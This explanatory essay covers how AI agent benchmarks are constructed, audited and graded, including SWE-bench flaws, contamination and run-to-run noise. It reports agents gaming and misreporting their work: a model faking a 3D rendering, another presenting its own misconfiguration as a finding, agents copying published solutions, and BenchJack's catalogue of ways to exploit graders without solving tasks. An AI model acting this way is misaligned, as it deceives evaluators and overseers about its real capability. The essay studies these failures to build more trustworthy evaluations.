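A software project's history already contains most of what a benchmark task needs. A user's bug report can serve as the request, and the code before the fix can serve as the environment. The programmer's fix proves that the task is solvable, and the project's tests grade the agent's work. In SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 such tasks, some tests must change from failing to passing, and others must keep passing to show that the agent's fix broke nothing else.

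This method has two well-known weaknesses. The programmer wrote the tests with one repair in mind, so they may reject a different repair that works, and models may have seen the published solution during training. A more important weakness for research on incomplete requests is that SWE-bench Verified keeps only detailed reports. This makes failures easier to interpret but discards the naturally vague reports that such research needs.

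Freelance work provides similar records outside software. Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety built the Remote Labor Index from paid projects in fields such as architecture, design and data analysis. The median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and was worth $200. Scale AI chose freelance work because each project is self-contained and comes with a clear brief, a price and a deliverable. This choice, too, favours complete requests over the less complete ones that managers send to coworkers.

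Grading such projects takes expert attention. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes a case in which GPT-5.5 faked a rendering of a 3D model. A grader has to open the model and inspect its geometry to notice the fake, and an AI judge has the same trouble doing this as the agents it is judging. The best agent's success rate had risen from 2.5% to 16% in eight months, so these tasks may not stay difficult for long, but a grading method that needs less expert attention would still have to catch fakes.

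WildChat, a public collection from 2024, contains about a million conversations between users and ChatGPT. Researchers can use it to study how people phrase requests, but the conversations are chats rather than agent tasks. The logs also don't include the user's files or a statement of what the user wanted, so researchers can't rerun a request and check the result. AgentIF, the test based on real agent applications, has 707 instructions from 50 applications. Much of that text is standing instructions from developers, who write at greater length and with more care than a user in a hurry. According to Zhou and Shbita, AgentIF extends the range of instructions without improving how answers are judged.

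### Generating problems from a formal model

A program can also generate the tasks. *Scaling LLM Planning* (Kang, 2025) introduced NL2Flow, in which every problem starts as a formal description of some actions and the information each one needs. For example, a visa application needs a passport and an address. An action can run only when all its inputs are known. The user can supply some missing inputs, but others can come only from another action.

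To create a problem, the program sets up 30 pieces of information and between two and five actions. It links some of the actions, so that one produces what another needs, and picks one or two as the goal. It then writes the problem twice, once in English for the language model and once in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. A conventional planning program uses the PDDL version to check the model's answer. A plan is sound if it can be carried out, valid if it also reaches the goal, and optimal if no shorter plan reaches the goal. Kang aimed for ten problems for every workable combination of settings and produced 2,296 in total without human labelling.

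This method meets two of the requirements very well. The planner accepts any valid plan, even an unexpected one, and the program can generate new problems whenever the old ones leak into training data. It can also generate unsolvable problems, which all the models had difficulty recognising. On the solvable problems, the best model, Llama 3.1 405B, found a valid plan about 85% of the time and an optimal one 69%of the time.

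The dataset's weakness is realism. No problem needs more than eight steps to solve, and the problems omit some features of Kang's own example, a business trip. In that example, the agent has to use the airport as the starting point of one taxi ride and the destination of another, but none of the 2,296 problems requires it to reuse a value in a new role.

The English descriptions also lack the gaps that people leave, because the program writes out everything in the formal description. It could produce a request like the sales manager's only if someone added a rule about returned goods and then told the program to leave it out. Wording can affect results even when the description is complete. Llama 3.3 70B found valid plans, or correctly identified that none existed, for 77% of the problems with a wordy description and 60% with a concise one.

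### Removing information from complete tasks

AM-Bench and Ambig-SWE took complete tasks with known answers and removed information from them. The original text then records what the user wanted, and the original grader still works.

In *AmbiK*, Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) used language models to write pairs of instructions for a kitchen robot. They listed more than 750 kitchen items and foods and drew from the list at random to stock 1,000 kitchens. One model wrote a clear task for each kitchen. A second model turned it into an ambiguous one and added a question that would resolve the ambiguity. In one pair, the robot is told to pour coffee into "a ceramic mug" in the clear version and "a mug" in the ambiguous one, and the kitchen has both a ceramic mug and a glass mug. Three members of the team reviewed the results and agreed on more than 95% of their labels. The kitchens exist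 only as lists of objects, so AmbiK can test whether a model notices an ambiguity but not what happens if it acts on the wrong interpretation.

LHAW, by Pu and colleagues, is a collection of tasks that agents can carry out, and it tests whether each removal of text matters. The researchers first chose tasks that models could do with full information, so that later failures would be due to the missing text. From SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks, they kept the 417 with at least three tests that the repair had to turn from failing to passing. From those, they kept 100 that all three reference models had solved at least once in three attempts. They needed a looser criterion for TheAgentCompany, because only 7 of the 33 tasks they considered had ever been fully solved. There they kept 13 tasks on which the models passed at least half of the checkpoints on average.

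A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then marks each piece of the request that could be removed and labels it as part of the goal, the constraints, the inputs or the context. It can use the reference solution or the grader's checkpoints to see which pieces matter. It gives each piece two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality is whether the task would fail without the piece, and guessability is whether an agent could work it out from the rest. Together they determine which pieces to remove first:

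$$\text{priority} = \text{criticality} \times (1 - \text{guessability})$$

Suppose the sales manager had written out her whole request. The rule about returns might score 1 for criticality and 0 for guessability, which gives it the highest priority, 1. The name of the address list is just as critical, but an agent might find it in last month's emails, so a guessability of 0.5 would lower its priority to 0.5. The current month would get a priority of 0 because any agent can look up the date.

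The next step is to remove one or two pieces. The software can delete a piece or replace it with a vague phrase ("the file") or a generic one ("appropriate format"). The published tasks use only deletion. In a separate test, vague phrases were sometimes harder for agents than deletions, because agents confidently guessed wrong when a deletion might have prompted them to ask a question.

Finally, agents attempt each shortened task several times, and the researchers compare which checkpoints each attempt passed. If every attempt fails, the variant is outcome-critical. If at least one succeeds but the results differ, it is divergent. If all succeed, it is benign, since the agents could evidently fill in the missing information themselves.

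Deleting a detail sometimes leaves a different but complete request. Without the age range, "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" becomes a request for all users, and an agent that lists them all has followed it correctly. When every attempt fails in the same way, a language model therefore judges whether the agents did what the shortened request asked. If they did, the researchers classify the request as a new task and discard it. Of 233 candidates from TheAgentCompany, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 divergent, 15 benign and 18 new tasks.

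The researchers then sampled from the candidates to get a mix of the three classes, so the totals don't show how often a missing detail matters in practice.

| Source | Outcome-critical | Divergent | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |
| TheAgentCompany | 40 | 30 | 15 | 85 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 31 | 34 | 35 | 100 |
| All | 121 | 94 | 70 | 285 |

Trials are better evidence of which details matter than a researcher's opinion, but the resulting classes depend on the models tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved nearly half of the outcome-critical software tasks without being able to ask for the missing information, so that information wasn't always critical for it. A newer model may guess more of it.

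Luck also affects how variants are classified. An agent with a 40% chance of solving a shortened task will fail all three attempts about 22% of the time (0.6 cubed), which would make the variant look outcome-critical. Agents' results vary on complete tasks too, so some divergent variants might have been just as unpredictable without the deletion. Running the complete version the same number of times and comparing the results would help show which differences come from the deletion. As with AM-Bench, the deleted details may not be the ones people forget.

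### Paying experts to write and grade tasks

Companies with larger budgets pay professionals to write tasks based on their own jobs. For GDPval, which OpenAI published in 2025, experienced professionals from 44 occupations wrote 1,320 tasks. Other professionals compared the models' work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. OpenAI released 220 of the tasks and kept the rest private. This approach produces realistic documents and lets graders accept many different good answers, but experts must spend hours grading each new model's work.

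Building a dataset also requires deciding which jobs to include. GDPval selected industries by their share of the US economy. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) calls this a mistake, because AI's effects are very uneven and the most expensive models will be worth using only in some fields. Its benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks, made with 14 specialised data companies, in 11 fields that include chip design, law and quantitative trading. It deliberately leaves out government and real estate. This selection is reasonable for tracking the most advanced models, but a company choosing an agent for routine office work would learn little from it.

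Expert-written tasks can reproduce some of the disorder of real work. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, in which agents work on projects that would last several weeks, using thousands of emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data files. The top-scoring model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of the 91 tasks, and on 31 tasks no model met even half of the criteria. The low scores don't show whether the agents missed something in the files or lacked the skill to use it. People who write a task for a test may also explain it more fully than they would to a colleague, because they know a stranger will attempt it.

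### Testing agents on an organisation's own work

An organisation that tests agents on its own work avoids several of these problems because it has the files, knows what it wanted, and needn't publish the solutions. Epoch AI started with a small trial, described in *How close is AI to taking my job*. One researcher gave agents three tasks that people had done there, most of them from his own job, and the agents failed all three.

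In October 2026, Epoch tested six models on 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the graders used the same criteria they would apply to an employee, and that a score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place with 65%, but all of their outputs would have needed revision if a person had submitted them.

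Grading by hand revealed faults that a simple script would probably have missed. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A script that checked only for a finished experiment and a written conclusion would have passed this work.

Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the employee standard. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were nearly tied at the top of Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. But on Epoch's own work, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. An employer with similar work who relied on the index would have had no reason to prefer Fable.

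The test is too small to establish how large the difference is. With 11 tasks, as in October, a single task can change a model's average by up to nine points, so a 17-point lead could come from a few tasks that happened to suit Fable. Another employer's tasks might favour GPT-6.2 Astra. Scores from different rounds may not be comparable, because Epoch retires tasks once models can do them. It had already removed a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually complete on the first try, and now partly automates that work. Other organisations can copy the method, but they can't check Epoch's result unless Epoch shares its tasks.

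### Whether a test should leave the obvious unsaid

In one of Epoch's tasks, Fable 5.1 received many examples of the organisation's graphics and had to design a new one. It crammed in too much information, while Epoch's own designer made a clean, simple chart. Most employers would think it fair to fail the model for this, even if nobody had told it how much to include. Benchmark builders disagree about how far a test may hold models to requirements it doesn't state.

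Suppose a task asks an agent to write a program that saves old versions of the files in a project folder. A competent programmer would make sure the program can't overwrite files outside that folder, even if the instructions don't mention it. If the instructions do state this rule, the benchmark can test whether the agent follows it, but not whether the agent would have thought of it. Once the instructions include every such rule, the task mainly tests whether an agent can carry out a plan that someone else has thought through. Agents could then improve a great deal on the benchmark without becoming much more useful to people who write short requests.

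The objection is that it is unfair to fail an agent for breaking a rule it never received. Doing so also affects what the score means. If competent programmers disagree about whether the rule is necessary, a test that enforces it partly measures whether an agent shares the test writers' opinion. An agent can also improve its score by learning the test writers' habits.

Ivanova and colleagues use the philosopher Paul Grice's norms of cooperative conversation to decide which omissions are acceptable. A person who asks for a salad doesn't have to mention washing the vegetables, but should say so if they want them unwashed. A robot should therefore seldom ask about common sense, which accounts for 42.5% of AmbiK's pairs. It should always ask about personal preferences, such as which mug to use, which account for 42%. The remaining 15.5% concern safety, such as which plates can go in a microwave.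 The robot should still limit its questions about safety, but an obvious question is less of a nuisance here because a mistake could hurt someone.

This answers the objection only if the authors are right about what is obvious. AmbiK's three reviewers agreed, but they all belonged to the team that built the dataset. A stronger check would be to give the short request to several people who do that kind of work and count how many meet the unstated requirement. If nearly all do, it is fair to expect the same of an agent. If only some do, the grader should accept both results or the agent should be able to ask someone.

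LHAW adds a simulated user who answers only questions about the deleted pieces and tells the agent to use its own judgement about everything else. This removes much of the unfairness, since the agent can get the missing information. An agent that never thinks to ask is still penalized, which is unfair when nobody could have suspected the missing requirement.

The sales manager's rule about returns is one of these. A capable new employee wouldn't guess it from her ten words, and might not know to ask. But if last month's report were in the shared folder, with a line for returned goods, you could expect the employee to look at it and follow its example. A benchmark that included the report could fairly fail an agent that counted the returns.

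## When the grader checks something other than the stated goal

Many graders enforce rules the agent had no way to learn. Others reject correct work because it differs from the answer the test writer had in mind, or pass work that is wrong. The score then partly measures how well an agent matches the grader, rather than how well it does the task.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for a trustworthy score. Task validity means an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to test. Outcome validity means the grader passes an agent's work if and only if the agent has done the task. The sales manager's task lacks outcome validity because its script passes a report with the wrong total. It would lack task validity if the address book had no list for her eight people, since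 even a perfect agent would fail. It would also lack it if the agent could copy a finished report from the folder.

The table shows four errors that a benchmark could make with her task.

| Error | Example | Direct effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting good work | The script looks for the label "total", but a correct report says "revenue" | Too low |
| Accepting bad work | The script finds the label "total" and never checks the amount | Too high |
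| Demanding the unstated | The script expects a total without returns, but nothing the agent can see mentions them | Too low |
| Misleading the agent | The request says to count every sale, but the script expects a total without returns | Too low |

Real tasks can mislead agents too. One task in SWE-Bench Pro comes from a project whose "is not one of" check originally did the same thing as its "is one of" check. The project's programmers later fixed the mistake, but the benchmark uses tests from before the fix, so an agent fails if it writes the check correctly.

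### SWE-bench and its first clean-up

The best-documented grading errors are in SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark with tasks from the histories of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent has to resolve an issue (a bug report or feature request) with a patch (a code change) that passes tests it can't see. Programmers wrote many of these tests to check their own fixes, so the tests can depend on details that the issue doesn't mention.

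OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reported that the library ignored a setting called `copy` and asked, "Is there anything I am missing?" To pass, an agent had to make the library warn that the setting was being phased out, using the exact words the programmers had chosen in a discussion the agent couldn't see.

To remove such tasks, OpenAI had 93 developers review 1,699 of them. Three developers rated each task separately, and OpenAI discarded it if any of them found a serious problem. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. In all, 68.3% of the tasks failed the review, and OpenAI chose 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Scores also rose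 among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the review removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

The review focused on faults that make scores too low, but SWE-bench also passed wrong patches. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual check of 251 patches from an agent that used GPT-4. Of these, 12.75% were wrong but passed the tests, and in 32.67% of cases the issue already contained the solution. In another study of three systems on SWE-bench Verified, 7.8% of their passing patches were wrong.

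### OpenAI's audit of the hard tasks

By February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, up only six points in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were limiting the score, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they found.

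The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution, and in 18.8% they checked for features the description didn't mention. Another 5.1% had different problems.

One task with narrow tests involves fixing pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of the classes in a Python program. The issue reports that pyreverse ignores type hints, which state what kind of value a variable should hold. The programmer who fixed this put part of the new code in a function called `get_annotation`. The tests import that function by name, but the issue never mentions it. If an agent solves the problem without a function of that name, the test file can't load, so the tests never check the diagrams.

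A task with wide tests comes from SymPy, a mathematics library. Its function `nthroot_mod` looks for whole numbers $x$ that satisfy

$$x^n \equiv a \pmod p,$$

which means that $x^n$ and $a$ leave the same remainder after division by $p$. The issue points out that the function misses a solution when $p$ divides $a$. With $n = 5$, $a = 17^2$ and $p = 17$, for example, one solution is $x = 0$, because 0 and $17^2$ both leave a remainder of 0. An agent that reads the issue only has to add this missing solution. But the programmer's change resolved three issues at once, and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the fault in the description and then failed the tests for the other two.

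The 59.4% applies only to tasks that OpenAI picked because a model struggled with them. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500. Epoch AI had estimated 5% to 10%, partly because the projects' maintainers had accepted every fix in the set, but a sound fix can still come with tests that no other fix would pass. The true share may be higher than 16.4%, because the audit left out the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently. Their tests are unlikely to reject every reasonable solution, but they could accept wrong ones.

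If all 82 flawed tasks were impossible, no model could score more than 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time.

### What a model remembers

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One comes from Django, a framework for building websites. The tests require a new option called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added an option with this name around version 4.1. Information about the option was probably in its training data.

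Researchers call a benchmark contaminated if a model's training data included the benchmark's tasks or solutions. Contamination distorts scores more when tasks are vague. A capable model can solve a fair task without remembering the solution, but memory may be the only reliable way to pass a task with a hidden requirement. Suppose a benchmark has 85 fair tasks and 15 with hidden requirements, and two equally skilled models each solve 80% of the fair ones. If one model also passes ten of the flawed tasks because it remembers their solutions, and the other passes none, they score 78% and 68%.

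The 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had risen in six months. The model may have passed some of them by guessing a conventional name instead of remembering it.

To see how widespread contamination was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had the solutions and 15 turns to draw out whatever the other model had memorized. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. A second judge checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't given away too much. The test shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but it doesn't measure how many points this added to their scores.

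Companies still publish scores that memorisation may have raised. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both added footnotes about memorisation to coding scores in their launch announcements. A buyer who reads only the headline score will miss these footnotes.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found fewer signs of contamination. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which Ganhotra dates to July 2026, retracts that recommendation and estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. By then, scores on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

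An automated filter first checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. These tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, agents based on Codex investigated each task several times by inspecting the project's code, running tests and studying failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five experienced software engineers reviewed each task and formed their own opinion before seeing the filter's analysis.

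| | Agents and a researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 | 249 |
| Share of the 286 flagged tasks | 70% | 87% |
| Share of all 731 tasks | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Share of all tasks with lenient tests as the main fault | 4.1% | 9.4% |

The two reviews agreed on the type of fault in 74% of cases. The engineers more often found several faults in one task, and they noticed lenient tests more than twice as often. OpenAI concludes that the agents were conservative. The engineers may also have counted some descriptions as too vague when the surrounding code would have made them clear, which the agents were instructed to check for. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter hadn't flagged, so the audit can't show how many broken tasks the filter missed.

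If the 30% of tasks that OpenAI considers broken were impossible, no model could score more than 70%, so at least ten points of an 80.3% score must have come from those tasks. Lenient tests explain some of these passes, but neither review found enough tasks with lenient tests to explain them all. To pass the others, models must have met a hidden requirement or overcome misleading instructions by guessing, remembering or finding the original solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

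Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published its conclusion but not its verdict on each task. Outsiders therefore can't check the audit or rescore models on the sound tasks alone. Independent checks would be useful because OpenAI's models compete on this benchmark. Keeping only tasks that models have solved, as Pu and colleagues did for LHAW, should remove impossible tasks but not those with lenient tests.

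### Whether maintainers would accept the work

Even fair and thorough tests check only whether code works, and a project's maintainers want more than that. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, reviewed 296 patches by AI agents without knowing which came from AI. They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes and approved 68% of them, although the projects had accepted all 47. After an adjustment for this strictness, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the agents' adjusted acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below their test score.

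The maintainers rejected some patches for poor style and others because they broke other code or didn't fix the issue. Unlike human contributors, the agents had no chance to respond to comments, so they might have produced acceptable patches with a second try. The newest models in the comparison were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later ones may do better.

The maintainers also reviewed patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. This can be consistent with OpenAI's audit, because the audit counted tasks whose tests could reject a correct solution, and a patch that fails such a test may well be wrong anyway. The sample is also small.

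Some benchmarks now grade solutions by maintainers' standards. In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), open-source maintainers write the grading criteria, and a solution that fails an essential one scores zero. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. Cognition, which sells its own coding agent, wants the benchmark to measure how well models respect constraints that users leave unstated. Testing unstated constraints makes the benchmark more realistic, but how much the scores mean depends on whether other competent programmers would share the maintainers' expectations.

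### Passing without doing the work

Some graders give credit for doing nothing. τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, includes requests that an agent should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The correct result is an unchanged database, which an agent that never acts also produces. Zhu and colleagues found that 38% of the airline tasks were of this kind, so a do-nothing agent scored 38%, compared with 35% for an agent based on GPT-4o. The grader correctly checks that the database is unchanged, but the tasks lack task validity because an agent can pass them without knowing any ticketing rules.

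Zhu and colleagues turned such lessons into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers tasks, graders and reporting. Its checks include whether the agent can access the correct answers and whether an automatic solver can complete each task. They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had weaknesses in reporting.

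The errors raised some scores and lowered others. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, overstated how often the code was correct by about 31 points. In one part of OSWorld, a test of computer use, 13 of 46 tasks had stopped working because websites had changed, which lowered one agent's score by 28 points.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, automated the search for ways to score without doing the tasks. Their system, BenchJack, directs a coding agent to inspect a benchmark. It found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks, in eight classes:

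- The agent and the grader share an environment.
- The agent can reach the answers.
- The grader runs code that the agent supplies.
- The agent's output can sway a language model that acts as judge.
- The grader matches text too loosely.
- The scoring rules have gaps.
- The grader trusts results that the agent could have altered.
- The agent has more permissions than it needs.

BenchJack reached nearly perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench and both versions of SWE-bench discussed above, without solving any tasks. Repairs worked well only where the basic design was sound. Three rounds of repairs cut the share of vulnerable tasks to under 10% on four benchmarks, including OSWorld and WebArena, where it fell to zero. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, BenchJack still found ways around the first round of repairs.

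These results show what an agent could do, but not how often agents do it. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence in 2,385 records of actual runs from 15 benchmarks. They define protocol validity as the requirement that an agent use the intended ability to earn its score, given everything it can see and change during the test. An exposed answer makes a score misleading only if the agent uses it and the grader gives credit for the result.

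The share of runs with a misleading score or similar problem was 67.0% among successful runs on Frontier Science, mostly because agents had found and copied published solutions, and 66.7% on AutoLab. No other set exceeded 21.7%, and five had no such runs. The figures for SWE-bench Verified (21.7%) and SWE-Bench Pro (10.8%) come from runs the researchers had already picked out as suspicious, so they don't show how common the problem is. A language model judged the runs. In a check against 53 human-labelled runs from Frontier Science, it found 29 of 38 copied solutions and wrongly flagged two others.

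### Better tests

Tests should be stricter if they accept bad work and more flexible if they reject good work. These two faults are easy to confuse. For example, Wang and colleagues cite OpenAI's February audit as evidence that wrong solutions could pass, but the audit found tests that rejected correct ones.

Stricter tests can also reject correct patches. *SWE-ABS* (2026) adds tests to cover code that the existing tests don't reach and to catch plausible but wrong patches that they accept. Its researchers inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and found that 53 tasks had tests tied to details of the original fix, according to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review of the field. They revised or removed those tests. The resulting set rejected 2,184 (about 20%) of 11,041 patches that had previously passed.

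*SWE-Proof* (2026) reports a similar figure. For 26.8% of the agent patches that had passed every test, an automated auditor was able to write new tests that the original fix passed and the patch failed. Some of these patches may still be correct, because an issue can leave open the behaviour that the new tests check.

*Longtail-SWE* (2026) repaired both tests that rejected correct patches and tests that accepted wrong ones. In one task, three patches by Claude Opus 5.5 met the stated requirement but failed because they didn't copy a choice made in the original fix. All three passed the corrected tests. In another task, the tests covered only some of the relevant error types and accepted a wrong patch.

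### People and models as reviewers

At least 82 flawed tasks got through OpenAI's 2024 human review, even though an objection from any one of three developers was enough to remove a task. Reviewers have to imagine solutions that nobody has written yet. They can judge a test more easily once a strong model has produced a reasonable solution that fails it.

Reviewers can also disagree about what is reasonable. Reviewers of candidate tasks for *SWE-sweep* (2026) judged whether every reasonable fix would pass the hidden tests. Their verdicts were unanimous for only 86% of the tasks. One test required the exact wording of an error message, so an equally good fix with a different message would have failed.

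Language models can check far more tasks than people can. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) describes an auditing agent that inspected files and ran code across 168 benchmarks. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) uses a model to compare each task's instruction, reference solution, grader and environment, then sends likely contradictions to experts, who decide. Having models flag problems and experts judge them fits the results from SWE-Bench Pro, where agents found most of the broken tasks but judged fewer of them broken than the engineers did.

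Using a model to grade an agent's work is riskier, because its scores can depend on features unrelated to quality, such as the order or length of the answers. Models are also poor at detecting when an agent falsely reports success, partly because they give too much weight to confident language.

### Scoring the process

Researchers can also keep the grader and examine how an agent earned its score. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) applied four checks to runs recorded as passes. They reran the benchmark's grader on the saved work, traced whether the answer came from something the agent had computed, compared the agent's final claim with the result, and repeated each task five times. All four checks were cleared by 19 of 84 passes (22.6%) on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks, and by 76 of 180 (42.2%) on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

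These percentages include more than grader errors. The most common reason for rejecting a pass on Terminal-Bench was that the agent's results varied between runs, so many of those passes may have been correct. The check on where an answer came from can also miss cases, because an agent can invent a value and then have a program print it. The final decisions follow fixed rules, and a language model only labels some of the evidence, by a majority of three votes.

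Process checks are most useful when the user cares how the agent reaches a result, as with the customer's confirmation, which τ-bench's grader can't detect. Sediqin and colleagues cite research in which 27% to 78% of reported successes had violated the required procedure. But a process check can also require steps that the task never stated, as when AM-Bench failed a correct access-log report because the agent had skipped some. A fair process score would penalise only steps that break a stated rule or one that any competent worker would know.

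### How grading errors affect a comparison

A faulty grader can hide a real improvement or create a false one. Suppose a new method raises an agent's true success rate by ten points. If 30% of the tasks are impossible for both versions of the agent, or both pass them whatever they do, the measured gain will be only about seven points.

A grader's faults create false gains when they favour one version of the agent. Suppose the new instructions that raised the office agent's score from 60% to 65% included a reminder to label every figure. A script that searches for the word "total" would pass the new version more often, even if its sums were no better. Labelling figures would then be an evaluation shortcut, a behaviour that the grader rewards on many tasks although it doesn't serve the stated goal. A system that keeps changing an agent to raise its score is especially likely to find such shortcuts.

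Researchers can test for this by saving the outputs of both versions of the agent, correcting the grader without knowing which version will benefit, and then regrading both sets. *Longtail-SWE* likewise graded identical patches before and after the repairs. Because the outputs stay the same, any change in the gap between the two versions' scores comes from the grader. If the office agent's five-point gain shrinks to one point, the other four came from the script's faults.

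## How much scores differ between identical runs

Regrading saved outputs shows how much of a gain comes from the grader, but not what the agents would have scored in another run. An agent with the same instructions, tools and settings usually gets a slightly different score each time it runs. This run-to-run noise could account for the office agent's whole rise from 60% to 65%.

### Where the differences come from

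A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software running it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. At temperature 0, it always picks the most likely one.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) lists other ways that chance enters a run. The computers running the model may calculate slightly different probabilities. The harness may build a different prompt because a search returned different documents, or it may retry a call that timed out. A web page or database may have changed since the last run. Researchers can often make the random picks repeatable by fixing the seed, the number that starts the software's random draws, but websites can still change. Researchers can also record the tools' responses and replay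 them, though this works only while the agent makes the same calls.

### Why temperature 0 doesn't remove the noise

Temperature 0 removes the random picks, but rounding errors remain. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in a 16-bit format that language models commonly use. Adding the 1.0 second instead of last changes the final digit. A model performs a huge number of additions for each token, and their order depends on the hardware and on how many requests the server processes together.

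A tiny rounding difference can change which token a model picks when two are nearly tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, but "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another, and the two answers differed from that word on.

Yuan and colleagues ran four small models at temperature 0 on 12 hardware setups, varying the type and number of processors and the number of requests in a batch. The accuracy of one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 9.15 points on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, and 1.04 points on a set of 500 mathematics problems. Calculating with 32-bit numbers removed nearly all of this variation.

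People who use a model over the internet can't control the batch size, which depends on how many other customers are sending requests. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab considers this the main reason that hosted models give varying answers (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that changing only the load on a server changed a model's answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

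Some server software has modes that prevent this, but in Xin and colleagues' tests these modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token. *LLM-42* (2026) suggests that the slowdown may be why developers use such modes mostly for debugging and verification. Xin and colleagues' own method took only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long, so speed may soon be less of an obstacle. Even with such a fix, answers can differ between types of processor, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026).

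Lowering the temperature can also make an agent much worse. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for programming, solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce variation between runs. If a model gets one true-or-false question right 60% of the time and another right 40% of the time, lowering the temperature may make it always get the first right and the second wrong. Its results then vary less between runs but more between questions, so the score depends more on which questions the test includes.

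### How one word changes an attempt

Picking a different word may only change how a chatbot phrases its answer, but it may lead an agent to run a different command, whose output becomes part of the agent's next prompt.

Bjarnason and colleagues compared two runs of the model Qwen3-32B at temperature 0. The task was to change Django's Paginator, which splits long lists into pages, so that programmers could loop directly over the pages. The runs were identical for the first 93 tokens, after which one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code." The first run searched a single file, inserted the new code in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched a whole folder, studied the code more carefully and solved the task.

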